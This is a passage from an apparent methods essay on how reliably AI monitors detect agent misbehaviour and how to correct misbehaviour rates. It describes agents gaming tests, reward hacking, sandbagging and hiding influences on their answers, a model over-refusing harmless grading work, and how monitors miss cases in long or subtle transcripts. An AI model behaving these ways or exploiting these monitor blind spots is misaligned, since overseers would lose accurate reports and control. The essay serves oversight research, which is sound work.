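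Assuming independence can overstate how many runs the grader flags, because whatever makes it miss the first deviation may make it miss the others. If the agent gives an explanation that the grader always accepts in half of the long runs, and the grader catches each deviation with probability 0.6 in the other half, the average per deviation is still 0.3, but the grader flags 47% of runs with three deviations. If it always catches either all three deviations or none, it flags 30%. A padding test that uses one deviation per run can therefore understate how often the grader flags real long transcripts, which may contain several.

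False alarms can accumulate in the same way. If each harmless step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a false alarm, the grader wrongly flags 0.2% of clean runs with 20 steps and 18% of those with 2,000.

### Padding tests with up to 800,000 tokens

Transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), while earlier benchmarks for monitoring agents rarely went beyond 100,000. In 2026 researchers ran padding tests at these greater lengths on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a prompt similar to the one Anthropic uses for automated monitoring after the fact. Each model answered only whether the transcript contained harmful actions.

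The researchers ran two kinds of test. In the first, they inserted a single obvious harmful action into a clean transcript and varied the transcript's length and the action's position. In the second, they took transcripts from MonitorBench, a benchmark in which the harmful actions are harder to spot, and added clean transcripts either only before each one or on both sides of it.

With 800,000 harmless tokens in front, the models missed the MonitorBench actions between 2 and 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. The effect of such an increase on sensitivity depends on the original miss rate. Doubling the misses takes one grader from a sensitivity of 0.99 to 0.98 and another from 0.75 to 0.50. A thirtyfold increase is only possible if the grader originally missed at most 3.3% of cases. The model with the steepest increase must therefore have caught nearly all the actions in the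 original transcripts, and a calibration set of transcripts that length would not have revealed the problem. The company's invented grader, which misses 10% of short cases and 70% of long ones, has a ratio of seven.

The transcript's position within the padding also affected detection. Without extended reasoning, detection fell to 5% when the MonitorBench transcript had 500,000 tokens before it and 100,000 after it. Obvious actions were also hardest to find in the middle. Chroma tried 11 positions and found no notable difference, but its models were answering a question about a sentence they had been told to look for. A new grader may or may not be affected by position, and an evaluator who adds padding only before the transcript will not find out.

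More reasoning before the verdict usually raised detection. With extended reasoning, Opus 4.6's detection rate fell much less when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. But GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when the padding came before the MonitorBench transcript, and Opus 4.6 did not always use its larger budget.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. The researchers adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts, but they didn't measure the rate precisely. Comparisons of one model with itself at different lengths are therefore more reliable than comparisons between models. A range of 0% to 2% is also wide for a correction. On the company's 2,850 clean long runs, it could mean anywhere from 0 to 57 false alarms, while the grader catches only 45 real cases in long runs. The tests are strong evidence that sensitivity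 falls with padding in these three models, but they don't show how far the apparent rate falls. They also cover only harmful actions confined to a short part of the transcript. Actions spread throughout it could be harder to detect.

### When clean transcripts look more suspicious

In *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), false alarms did vary with transcript length. Seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, read transcripts of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her debts, and rated how suspicious each transcript was from 1 to 5. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave clean transcripts higher scores than transcripts with a violation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference between the average scores of the two groups had shrunk to almost zero by 50,000 tokens.

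Yang and colleagues report average scores, not flags, so their results can't be converted directly into sensitivity and specificity. But an evaluator who flags every transcript above a fixed score will raise more false alarms if clean transcripts score higher as they get longer. The apparent rate could then stay level or rise even as the grader misses more cases. This happened when false alarms on long runs brought the company's corrected rate back to about 2.1%.

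The 30,000-token mark may partly reflect how the researchers built the transcripts. The original runs were around 20,000 to 30,000 tokens, and the researchers made longer ones by adding email and file searches. In the test for payments to a slightly wrong address, this filler made up 10% of the text at 20,000 to 30,000 tokens and 47% at 30,000 to 40,000. In the test for payments to the wrong person, it rose from 2% to 47%. The monitors may have been reacting to this sudden change in content as well as to length. In the test for a large payment split into several small ones, filler never exceeded about 10%. The longer transcripts in that test were mostly longer original runs, so it comes closer to comparing transcripts of naturally different lengths.

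Claude Haiku 4.5 also refused to assess many of the split-payment transcripts, so it neither flagged nor passed them. It refused all of those up to 40,000 tokens, apparently because it took the question for a request to help with money laundering. Above 50,000 tokens, it refused 87%. If the company's software records a refusal as "not flagged", every refused case becomes a miss.

Refusals still affect measured sensitivity with models of late 2026. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested monitors on finding the planted messages in 2,520 harmful conversations. It reports that GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516 of them. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all 1,779 that it answered but refused the other 741. Its sensitivity is 100% excluding refusals and 71% counting them as misses. Because all the conversations were harmful,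 these scores don't measure false alarms.

### Length affects some graders and not others

A near-perfect score on short transcripts doesn't guarantee one on long transcripts. Accuracy that stays the same as transcripts get longer isn't reassuring by itself either, because the grader may be doing no better than chance at every length. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked monitors whether an assistant had revealed one customer's data to another, and designed the task so that a single transcript could not settle the question. When monitors saw only one transcript, their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) stayed near chance, between 49.6% and 50.3%, from 2 turns to 64.

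Xu then gave seven models a second run with different data for the other customer, and a rule for comparing the two runs. Their average accuracy was 90.0% on single exchanges and 86.3% at 16 turns, but no single model followed this gentle decline. Between 2 and 64 turns, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B lost up to 39 points, while the other five models stayed level or gained up to 9. Because J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, a loss of 39 points lowers J by 0.78, enough to bring an almost perfect grader close to chance.

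The seven models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old by now, and the transcripts were synthetic, but the lesson about averages still holds. An evaluator can't reuse a length adjustment from someone else's grader, and a curve fitted to several graders together may describe none of them. The sweep also doesn't isolate the effect of padding. If a monitor reads the two runs one after the other, longer runs also put the two values it has to compare further apart in the text.

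### Finding errors in long runs

Some researchers give language models the harder task of naming the exact step at which a failed run went wrong. *DeFA* (2026) tests a method for this on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, the method named the right step in 45.8% of runs with 11 to 32 steps but in only 17.2% of runs with 33 to 130. The alternatives did worse at every length.

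Part of that decline occurs because a longer run has more steps to choose from, which makes the right one harder to pick. If run lengths are spread evenly within each band, a random guess would be right about 5% of the time in the shorter band and 1.4% in the longer one, a larger proportional drop than the method's. A grader that only has to say whether a run contains misbehaviour doesn't have to pick out a step, so these percentages don't measure its sensitivity.

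*Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear trend with length on one set of failed runs, using a small Qwen model. In that set, 31 runs exceeded 2,000 tokens, but results at that length are little evidence about transcripts of 500,000 tokens. On a second set, from hand-designed agent systems, finding the exact step became particularly difficult in very long runs.

People also find complicated runs hard to label. In a pilot, Fan and colleagues found that their annotators agreed less on tasks with complex tool use. They then gave annotators the official solutions and draft labels from three language models, with instructions to check every step independently. With this help, two annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. However, two people can overlook the same thing, so their agreement rate doesn't show how much they missed.

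If reviewers also miss more in long transcripts, the grader will look better than it is. Suppose the company's reviewers found 20 long cases, of which the grader caught 6, but overlooked another 10 that the grader also missed. The grader's measured sensitivity on long cases would be 6 out of 20, or 0.30, when it should be 6 out of 30, or 0.20. A padding test is less prone to this problem because reviewers can label the short version carefully before anyone adds the padding.

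### Changing the grader

Making the grader's sensitivity vary less with length also makes the correction depend less on the mix of cases. If the company raised sensitivity on long runs from 0.30 to 0.60 and kept its 80:20 calibration set, its corrected rate would be 1.8% instead of 1.4%, closer to the true rate of 2.2%.

The easiest remedy is to remind the grader, after each tool call in the transcript, to look for harmful actions. In the padding tests on GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reminders helped the models find obvious actions in long transcripts, but not the subtler MonitorBench actions with 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

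Another remedy is to grade the transcript at several points, cutting it off after a recent action each time. The same researchers found that more frequent grading caught more harmful actions, because the grader could see each one soon after it happened. However, the grader has to read much more text. Grading a 500,000-token transcript after each of 1,000 actions means reading about 250 million tokens, while grading after every fiftieth action takes about 5 million. Each grading can also raise a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per grading and ten independent gradings, the grader would flag 9.6% of clean runs. The company would get about 270 false alarms among the long runs, which contain only 150 cases of misbehaviour. Repeated gradings of the same material are unlikely to be independent, so the real increase should be smaller, but the company would have to measure it.

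Yang and colleagues divided the grader's work between two models. The first reads the full transcript and writes a neutral list of relevant facts, and the second judges only that list. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this kept the average scores of clean and violating transcripts more than 1.5 points apart for most kinds of violation, whereas the standard monitor had almost no gap. It also avoided the refusals. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the more complex tasks, and the neutral wording sometimes hid what was wrong with the split payments.

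It is hard to tell how much of this gain comes from extracting facts, because Yang and colleagues also wrote a separate extraction prompt for each kind of violation, specifying what the first model should look for. Xu's experiments suggest that such guidance helps at any length. On two-line exchanges where the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, adding one instruction to check the type raised average balanced accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. A company that wants to count misbehaviour it has not anticipated can't write such precise prompts and will probably gain less.

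*Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two-stage arrangement but first adds notes to the transcript. The notes show where each command came from and mark actions that affect security or go beyond the task. Links between commands help the monitor connect evidence scattered through the run. The paper reports a significant improvement for weak monitors with little added computation.

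Training has so far helped less. The researchers who ran the padding tests fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token transcripts into which they had inserted obvious harmful actions. The model became much better at a nearly identical test, but its improvement on padded MonitorBench transcripts was not statistically significant. Training it to check mock company records against a policy helped slightly with obvious actions but made it worse on MonitorBench. An evaluator who tests a remedy only on obvious planted cases may therefore conclude that it works when it doesn't help with the cases the grader was missing.

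After any of these changes, the old sensitivity and specificity no longer apply. The human labels remain valid, so the company can run the new grader on the 600 calibration runs without paying for more annotation. It must also regrade the 10,000 runs, because the 108 flags came from the old grader.

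## Testing whether subtlety and domain difficulty change what a grader misses

If padding makes no difference to the company's grader, something else must explain its misses on long runs. The misbehaviour in those runs may be harder to recognise, or the work around it may be harder to follow.

Subtlety alone could produce the company's figures. Suppose the grader catches 90% of obvious cases and 10% of subtle ones at any length, all the short cases are obvious, and three quarters of the long ones are subtle. Its sensitivity is then 0.90 on short cases and 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30 on long ones. The company could use 0.30 to correct the measured rate for long runs as long as that mixture lasted. If nine in ten long cases became subtle, with the grader and the length of the runs unchanged, sensitivity on long runs would fall to 0.18 and the company would estimate a true rate of 5% as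 3%.

### Rating subtlety without the grader's verdict

The *subtlety* of a case is how much a reader who is competent in the field needs in order to recognise the deviation. The reader may need context from elsewhere in the run, knowledge from outside it, or an inference about what the agent was trying to do. Raters can score the three separately:

| What the reader needs | Obvious | Moderate | Subtle |
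|---|---|---|---|
| Context | One action | Two or three linked steps | Most of the run |
| Outside knowledge | None | A written policy that the transcript leaves out | A fact that only a few insiders know |
| Inference about intent | None, because the action breaks a rule whatever its purpose | The agent's stated reason conflicts with what it did | A purpose that shows only in a pattern of small choices |

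The overall level can be the highest of the three scores, since a reader who lacks any one of these things will probably miss the deviation.

Calling a case subtle because a grader missed it would be circular. The company's grader missed 22 of its 100 calibration cases. If the company labels those 22 subtle and the other 78 obvious, the grader has a sensitivity of 0 on subtle cases and 1 on obvious ones, even if it missed the 22 by chance. Defining subtlety by another grader's misses is only slightly better, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Raters should not see the verdicts either, because they may then score the missed cases as subtler than they otherwise would.

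Ratings made without seeing the verdicts are worth testing because they can be wrong about what graders find hard. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, includes some false references designed to fool the checker and others that a language model made up. Three language models caught 92% to 100% of the designed ones but only 66% to 73% of the 90 made-up ones. The benchmark covers false references rather than actions by an agent, but an evaluator could be just as wrong about which kinds of misbehaviour are hard to spot.

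A subtle case also differs from an ambiguous one, because informed people agree about a subtle deviation once someone points it out but go on disagreeing about an ambiguous case. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether language models give up a correct position when a user pushes back. Two people labelled the same 30 answers and agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.395 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The language-model judge agreed with them about as well, at 0.405 to 0.469, and most disagreements were about answers that only partly gave in. The sample is small, but low scores like these suggest that the definition of misbehaviour is unclear, which a better grader can't fix. The evaluator should settle the definition first and report the remaining borderline cases separately.

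### Separating subtlety from domain difficulty

Subtlety is a property of the misbehaviour, while domain difficulty is a property of the task and depends on how competent the grader is at that kind of work. Deleting a customer's record against instructions is equally obvious in a web shop and in a chip-design program, though a grader may follow the rest of the web-shop run far more easily. Subtlety can also vary within one coding task, where an agent might delete a failing test, which is obvious, or loosen the test's tolerance until a wrong result passes, which is less obvious.

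A case that requires outside knowledge could count as either subtle or difficult for its domain. We class it as domain difficulty if a competent person in the field would already have that knowledge, as when the grader misses a wrong entry that an accountant would recognise at once. If the accountant would also need to know about a private agreement with one supplier, the case is subtle.

The evaluator can estimate domain difficulty by having the grader attempt a sample of the tasks. This requires reference answers, or at least a way to check the grader's answers, but no misbehaviour labels.

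### A test with matched cases

To measure both effects, the company needs the same kind of deviation at several levels of subtlety in several domains. It could start with 50 clean runs in each of three domains and write three versions of each run, one with an obvious deviation, one with a moderate one and one with a subtle one. In a coding run where the user has said not to weaken the tests, the agent might delete the failing test (obvious), change the expected value to match its own wrong output (moderate), or alter a shared settings file early on so that the test later passes (subtle). Harm and run length should stay the same across the versions, because otherwise a grader may flag the obvious one only because it looks more serious.

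Two people then rate the subtlety of each version. They know exactly what the agent did, but not what the grader decided or which level the writer intended. If their rating differs from the intended level, the company uses their rating. It then runs the grader on all 450 versions and reports sensitivity with an interval for each of the nine combinations of domain and level. With 50 cases in a combination and half of them caught, the 95% interval runs from 37% to 63%. With 20 cases it would run from 30% to 70%, which is too wide to detect any but a very large difference. Comparisons between levels are more precise than they would be if these intervals came from independent cases, because each set of three versions shares a base run.

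Grading the clean originals measures the grader's specificity in each domain. The company should add some clean runs that resemble the deviations, such as one where the user asked the agent to change the test. Otherwise a grader that flags every edit to a test file will seem good at catching subtle cases.

*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) used a similar matched design to study hidden influences on a model's answers rather than misbehaviour by an agent. Seven models received the same tasks with the same irrelevant detail, such as a complaint about an airline's treatment of its workers. In one version the user mentioned the detail in passing, and in the other the user told the model to act on it and hide that it had. A monitor based on GPT-5 then read the model's reasoning and judged whether the detail had affected its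 answer.

For everyday choices between two options, the monitor detected 62% of the influenced answers when the instruction was open and 16% when the detail came up in passing. For coding tasks in which the model chose a software library, it detected 94% and 93%. A company that tested subtlety only on coding tasks could therefore conclude that it doesn't affect detection, and use a single sensitivity for open and subtle cases in domains where the two differ greatly. Although the open instruction called for concealment, the models often repeated it in their reasoning, which made its influence easier to detect.

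### Defects that a judge noticed but did not report

*Catching One in Five* gives the most direct account of subtle failures in a working product, an agent that takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a Singapore coffee brand. The agent's developers read test conversations in full and compared the problems they found with the results of the automatic check that decides whether a conversation passes. In one batch, the check had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems (interval 6% to 55%). In another batch, of 100 conversations, it had caught none of 23 defects (upper limit 14%).

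The paper orders the defects by how much of the conversation a reader needs to see. It rates the chance of catching a defect as "medium" for an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language, which are visible in a single turn. The rating is "low" for items in the cart that the customer didn't order, "very low" for mishandled confirmations, and close to none for problems that span the session. In one example of this last kind, a customer asks the price of a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then says to confirm the order. To judge the agent's response, a reader has to remember an offer made three turns earlier.

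This ordering matches the context part of subtlety, but the ratings are verbal descriptions rather than measured rates. The counts are also poor evidence that the language model failed to recognise subtle defects, because the check never used the model's scores. A conversation failed only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule, so the check would have missed most quality problems, however obvious.

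The language model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. A keyword search classed 114 of the notes as describing problems with confirmations or the cart, which mostly take context from several turns to spot. But the scoring form had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), and 113 of the 114 ended up under brand voice. None made a conversation fail. Nobody matched the notes to the defects that people had confirmed, so they can't be used to calculate a sensitivity or a false-alarm rate. But they suggest that the model noticed many of the defects that the paper ranks as hardest to catch.

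*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found something similar in mathematics, where the failures are ordinary errors. A language-model judge scored solutions higher than expert markers did when they looked plausible or reached the correct conclusion. In two of the examples, the judge named the student's key mistake and still gave too high a score.

An evaluator should therefore read what the grader wrote about the cases it missed before concluding that it missed them because they were subtle. If the grader described the deviation but passed the run, a new category or a clearer threshold may help. If it wrote nothing about the deviation, it probably needs more context or knowledge. The correction should use the grader's sensitivity as measured on whatever output the company counts, so a deviation that the grader noted but didn't flag is still a miss.

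*Catching One in Five* covers only 30 recurring problems in one product, and the company that makes the product ran the study. Most of the problems are product faults, though taking an order without clear confirmation would count as misbehaviour under many definitions. The developers generated the conversations and deliberately included many of the kinds that cause trouble across several turns, so real customers would produce a different mix. Human reviewers also missed defects. When two people independently labelled 80 conversations, one found 15 defects and the other 9, with 8 in common, and seven of the eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had overlooked. As with long transcripts, defects that reviewers overlook can make the grader look better than it is. Planted cases avoid this because the person who writes them knows what the grader should find.

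### Miss rates and false alarms by kind of misbehaviour

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, did measure rates, and their subject is misbehaviour. Their benchmark pairs each of 1,505 misbehaving responses with a harmless response to the same or nearly the same request. They divide the misbehaviour into three categories, which they describe as increasingly implicit. The first, permission violations, includes harmful answers and insecure code. The second is sycophancy, in which a model that had answered correctly switches to a wrong answer because something in the prompt suggests it. The third is specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole to appear successful, for example by hard-coding the expected result.

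The table covers four monitors that were asked only for a verdict. It gives the share of misbehaviour each one missed, the share of harmless responses each one flagged, and the resulting J.

| Monitor | Permission violations | Sycophancy | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% missed, 29% false alarms, J 0.22 | 29%, 25%, J 0.46 | 18%, 50%, J 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1%, 47%, J 0.52 | 33%, 21%, J 0.46 | 10%, 65%, J 0.25 |
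| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6%, 40%, J 0.54 | 24%, 18%, J 0.58 | 21%, 55%, J 0.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 14%, 52%, J 0.34 | 49%, 14%, J 0.37 | 38%, 47%, J 0.15 |

Judged by misses alone, three of the four monitors do worst on sycophancy, but they also flag few harmless responses there. Judged by J, the same three do worst on specification gaming, where they flag about half of the harmless responses. GPT-4o-mini does worst on permission violations by both measures, even though that category is supposedly the most obvious, so an evaluator can't apply one grader's ranking of categories to another.

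Asking the monitors to quote evidence did not solve the problem. GPT-4o-mini's miss rate for sycophancy fell from 29% to 11%, but its false alarm rate rose from 25% to 55%, which lowered J from 0.46 to 0.34.

The categories are only a rough stand-in for subtlety, because they also differ in their tasks and in how the researchers collected the examples. To recognise sycophancy in a hard physics question, a monitor may need enough domain competence to know that the answer is wrong. Some labels are also doubtful. For harmful requests, the researchers used older pairs of responses in which people had preferred one over the other, and a preferred response isn't always harmless. Some "false alarms" on permission violations may therefore be correct.

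These monitors raise too many false alarms to have measured a rare misbehaviour rate. Even the lowest false-alarm rate for specification gaming, 47%, would produce about 4,600 false flags in the company's 10,000 runs, which contain 220 real cases. The rate might be lower on ordinary clean runs, because many of the benchmark's harmless responses are to prompts that tempt the model to cheat. The monitors are also cheap models from earlier generations, so the differences between categories are more informative than the rates themselves.

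Training a monitor on one category can widen those differences. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of secure and insecure code, which raised J on that kind of material from 0.46 to 0.97. On specification gaming in code, the share missed rose from 43% to 90%, while false alarms fell from 47% to 1%. J barely moved, from 0.10 to 0.09, so the training made the monitor flag gaming much less often without making it better at telling gaming from honest work. If a company measured almost perfect sensitivity on insecure code and used that figure for all misbehaviour, it would count only about a tenth of the gaming.

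### When the grader could not do the task itself

Most research on graders' competence concerns ordinary errors, because an answer key makes them easy to identify. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models grade one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, without access to an answer key. The researchers defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

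If we treat a wrong answer as the equivalent of misbehaviour, difficulty mainly lowered specificity. Graders rejected more correct solutions as the problems got harder, but the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. Many graders worked out their own answer and compared it with the given one, so when their own answer was wrong, they rejected correct solutions that disagreed with it. Such a mistake appeared in 39% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems. If graders of agents behave the same way, a hard domain will produce extra false alarms, which distort the measured rate of a rare misbehaviour much more than extra misses do.

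Sensitivity depended instead on which model had written the solution. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models contradicted themselves or made other surface mistakes, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. The mistakes therefore differed in subtlety within one domain. If a company upgrades its agent and misbehaviour becomes harder to spot in the same way, a sensitivity measured on the old agent will be too high for the new one. If sensitivity fell from 68% to 17%, the corrected rate would be a quarter of the true one, leaving false alarms aside.

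A more capable grader helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where its balanced accuracy rose steadily with its ability to solve them. On hard problems the gain was small. In mathematics, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, and on hard reasoning problems it was below chance. The models are old, so today's graders could solve many of these problems easily, but an evaluator still has to check whether a better grader helps in the domain where the current one fails.

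Other studies disagree about the direction of the errors. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges without a reference answer give too much credit to wrong answers, which lowers sensitivity. It also warns that judges with only a reference answer reject correct answers that the reference leaves out, and that averaging several judges doesn't remove an error they share. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), the judge caught 97% of the wrong answers to questions about legislation but also rejected 15% of the correct ones, sometimes for being vague. The sensitivity and specificity of Fiedler's judges also varied by subject.

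The kind of evidence a domain requires can affect what a grader misses, as can the knowledge it requires. *EVIDENT* (2026) compared three language-model judges with human labels on 126 runs by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Agreement was 88% to 92% overall and lowest on tasks where the evidence was visual, such as an icon or page layout. The judges and humans rarely disagreed about whether the agent had finished its task. They disagreed more about whether it had seen evidence for what it claimed, which is closer to what a misbehaviour grader has to judge.

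The evidence on human graders is less direct, and it again concerns ordinary error. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that agreement between language-model judges and people varies with the people's expertise. In *Beyond Case Law*, two raters reached a kappa of 0.88 without relying on specialist legal knowledge, because they had the official answer and the relevant documents for every question. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), experienced examiners marked language models' attempts at the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. One remarked that an answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", and a language model's grades differed substantially from the examiners'. Neither of the last two studies gave the same material to experts and non-experts, so they don't show how much expertise adds. They do suggest that reviewers without expertise should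 have an official solution or policy to consult.

### Subtlety is known only for the cases already found

The company can get the length and domain of all 10,000 runs from its logs, so it can count the runs in groups such as long coding runs or short accounting runs and calculate an apparent rate for each. It can also estimate each domain's difficulty without knowing where the agent misbehaved. Zhou and colleagues found the same patterns when they replaced their measure of difficulty with one that needed no correct answers.

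It can't do this for subtlety, because nobody can rate how subtle a run's misbehaviour is until someone has found it. The cases found so far also under-represent subtle misbehaviour. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.90 for obvious cases and 0.10 for subtle ones, only about 11 of the 108 flagged cases (10%) are subtle, although subtle cases make up half of all 220. A company that judged the agent by the flagged cases would think its misbehaviour is almost always obvious.

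The company could rate the flagged cases for subtlety and divide the number at each level by the grader's sensitivity at that level. Eleven subtle cases divided by 0.10 gives 110, which is about right. But if the 0.10 came from catching 4 of 40 planted cases, its confidence interval runs from 4% to 23%, and the estimate could be anywhere from about 50 to 280 subtle cases. If the grader never flags a certain kind of misbehaviour, there are no flagged cases to divide, so the company can find it only by having people read unflagged runs.

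## Collecting labelled cases that resemble the ones being counted

The grader caught 78% of the company's calibration cases but only 49% of the 220 cases in its 10,000 runs. For a more accurate estimate of sensitivity, the company needs calibration cases with the same mix of transcript lengths and subtlety as those 220, most of which it hasn't found. It can search ordinary runs for misbehaviour, plant misbehaviour in clean runs, or reuse cases that an earlier grader flagged, and the measured sensitivity depends on which method it uses.

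### Natural cases

A natural case is one that the agent produced without anyone telling it to misbehave. If the company draws runs at random from its 10,000 and labels them carefully, the cases it finds will have the same mix as all the cases in the 10,000, apart from chance variation. But labelling 1,000 random runs would turn up only about 22 cases, 7 of them short and 15 long.

Natural cases of misbehaviour can be scarce. The *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, contains 10,919 agent runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. Only 103 are natural examples of reward hacking, in which a model gets around a task's rules or constraints. METR also searched existing runs for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found none.

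METR found those 103 cases by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having a model classify some of the transcripts. People then reviewed every hit. The cases are therefore not a random sample. A keyword search favours cases where the agent describes its own cheating, and a grader will also catch those easily. Looking for unusual scores doesn't depend on what the agent wrote, but it favours exploits that worked. METR warns that the frequency of its labels is not a meaningful base rate, and a sensitivity measured on cases found this way has a similar problem.

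The source of the runs also matters. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, partly because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. A company that wants to count misbehaviour among its customers should therefore be wary of natural cases from a test suite.

### Planted cases

Planted cases are plentiful, and the evaluator knows their labels and can choose their length and position. The main risk is that they are too easy to spot. MALT includes 1,505 runs that METR produced by prompting or editing, and describes the prompted examples as "often obvious". Models often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task, so METR had a second model remove those remarks. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Only about one in ten of the dataset's confirmed cases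 are natural, so a single sensitivity calculated over all of them would be a poor guide to how well monitors catch natural misbehaviour.

A language model can write planted cases, but without guidance it may make them too easy. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 spent ten rounds building a test meant to be hard for AI research agents. When it had no human direction, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting test. On a test about replies to peer reviewers, Opus 5 scored 83 when a person had described the aim in one sentence, and 66 when a person had written a detailed specification and chosen the source material. Model reviewers flagged some tasks as textbook bugs and others for giving away the answer in a supporting file. Each test had only ten tasks, and the unguided model chose its own topic, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company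 that uses a model to write planted cases should give it real cases to imitate and specify the length, position and subtlety of each planted case.

A few natural cases can show whether the planted ones are too easy. Suppose the grader catches 60% of 80 planted long cases but only 30% of 20 natural ones. The difference is 30 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 53, so the company shouldn't use the planted figure for its correction. If the grader had caught 45% of the planted cases instead, the interval would include zero, and 20 natural cases would be too few to tell whether the planted ones were easier.

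### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Calibrating on obvious cases leads to spectrum bias, a known problem in medicine. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests* (1978) to explain why promising tests so often disappointed once doctors began using them.

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, developers measured the sensitivity of antibody tests on blood from people with symptoms and a positive PCR test, some of them in hospital. Researchers then used the tests on whole populations. Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, measured the effect of this difference using 856 blood samples from a survey of a German county. Their reference was a neutralisation assay, which measures how well blood stops a virus from infecting cells. They calculated sensitivity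 on all the samples, then on only the clear-cut ones, after removing 241 with intermediate results.

| Antibody test | Sensitivity, all samples | Sensitivity, clear-cut samples |
|---|---|---|
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |
| In-house IgG test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| Roche N | 93.9% | 100% |
| Roche S | 97.2% | 99.5% |

The figures from clear-cut samples were close to those the manufacturers had published. A survey that used a sensitivity of 95.9% for the YHLO test instead of 85.3% would report a corrected rate 11% too low, leaving false positives aside. The four tests also look more alike on clear-cut samples, where their sensitivities differ by 4 points instead of 12. Similarly, an evaluator who compares graders on flagrant misbehaviour may see little reason to prefer one to another. Specificity changed by less than 0.3 points for each test.

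If the calibration cases have the wrong mix and the right mix is known, the evaluator can reweight them. *Seroprevalence of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 IgG in Juba*, a survey of South Sudan's capital, used positive samples from patients in Boston to estimate the sensitivity of its antibody test. The researchers resampled these to be 80% mild infections and 20% severe ones, the mix they expected in Juba's young population, and got an estimate of 65.5%.

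Labelled cases may have to match the ones being counted on more than severity. Modelling in *Risk factors for SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence following the first pandemic wave*, a study of hospital staff in Sheffield, suggested that a test with an overall sensitivity of 80% might detect 89% of infections in people over 60 but 61% in those aged 30 or under. Likewise, a company that matched its calibration cases on subtlety could still misestimate its grader's sensitivity if those cases came from shorter runs than the ones being counted.

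### Cases that a grader has already found

The easiest natural cases to collect are in the runs that the grader flagged. If the company labels only those 108 runs, it will find that the grader caught 108 of 108 cases. The measured sensitivity will be 100%, because no case that the grader missed can enter the set, and the "corrected" rate will still be 1.08%. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It often arises when doctors order a biopsy only for patients whose first test was positive.

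Adding some unflagged runs doesn't fix the problem unless the company weights them. Suppose it labels all 108 flagged runs and a random 500 of the 9,892 others, and finds 6 more cases. Dividing 108 by 114 gives a sensitivity of 95%. But each of the 500 runs represents about 20 unflagged ones, so the 6 cases represent about 119, and the weighted sensitivity is 108/227, or 48%. That is close to the true 49%, though with only 6 missed cases in the sample, the interval runs from about 30% to 70%.

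Einhauser and colleagues weighted their samples for the same reason. The neutralisation assay was too laborious to run on all 4,185 people in the survey. They ran it on almost everyone who had tested positive on at least one of three antibody tests, but on only 426 of the 3,753 who had not. They then weighted each group by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Reusing cases that a different grader found causes a milder form of the bias. Suppose last year's grader also caught 90% of short cases and 30% of long ones. It would have found 63 short and 45 long cases among the 220. This year's grader, with the same sensitivities, would catch about 70 of those 108, or 65%, even if the two graders' errors on individual runs were unrelated. The corrected rate would be 1.7% instead of 2.2%. If both graders tended to miss the same individual cases, the error would be larger.

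Customer complaints and server logs can reveal cases that no grader flagged, though they favour misbehaviour that did visible damage.

### Errors in the trusted labels

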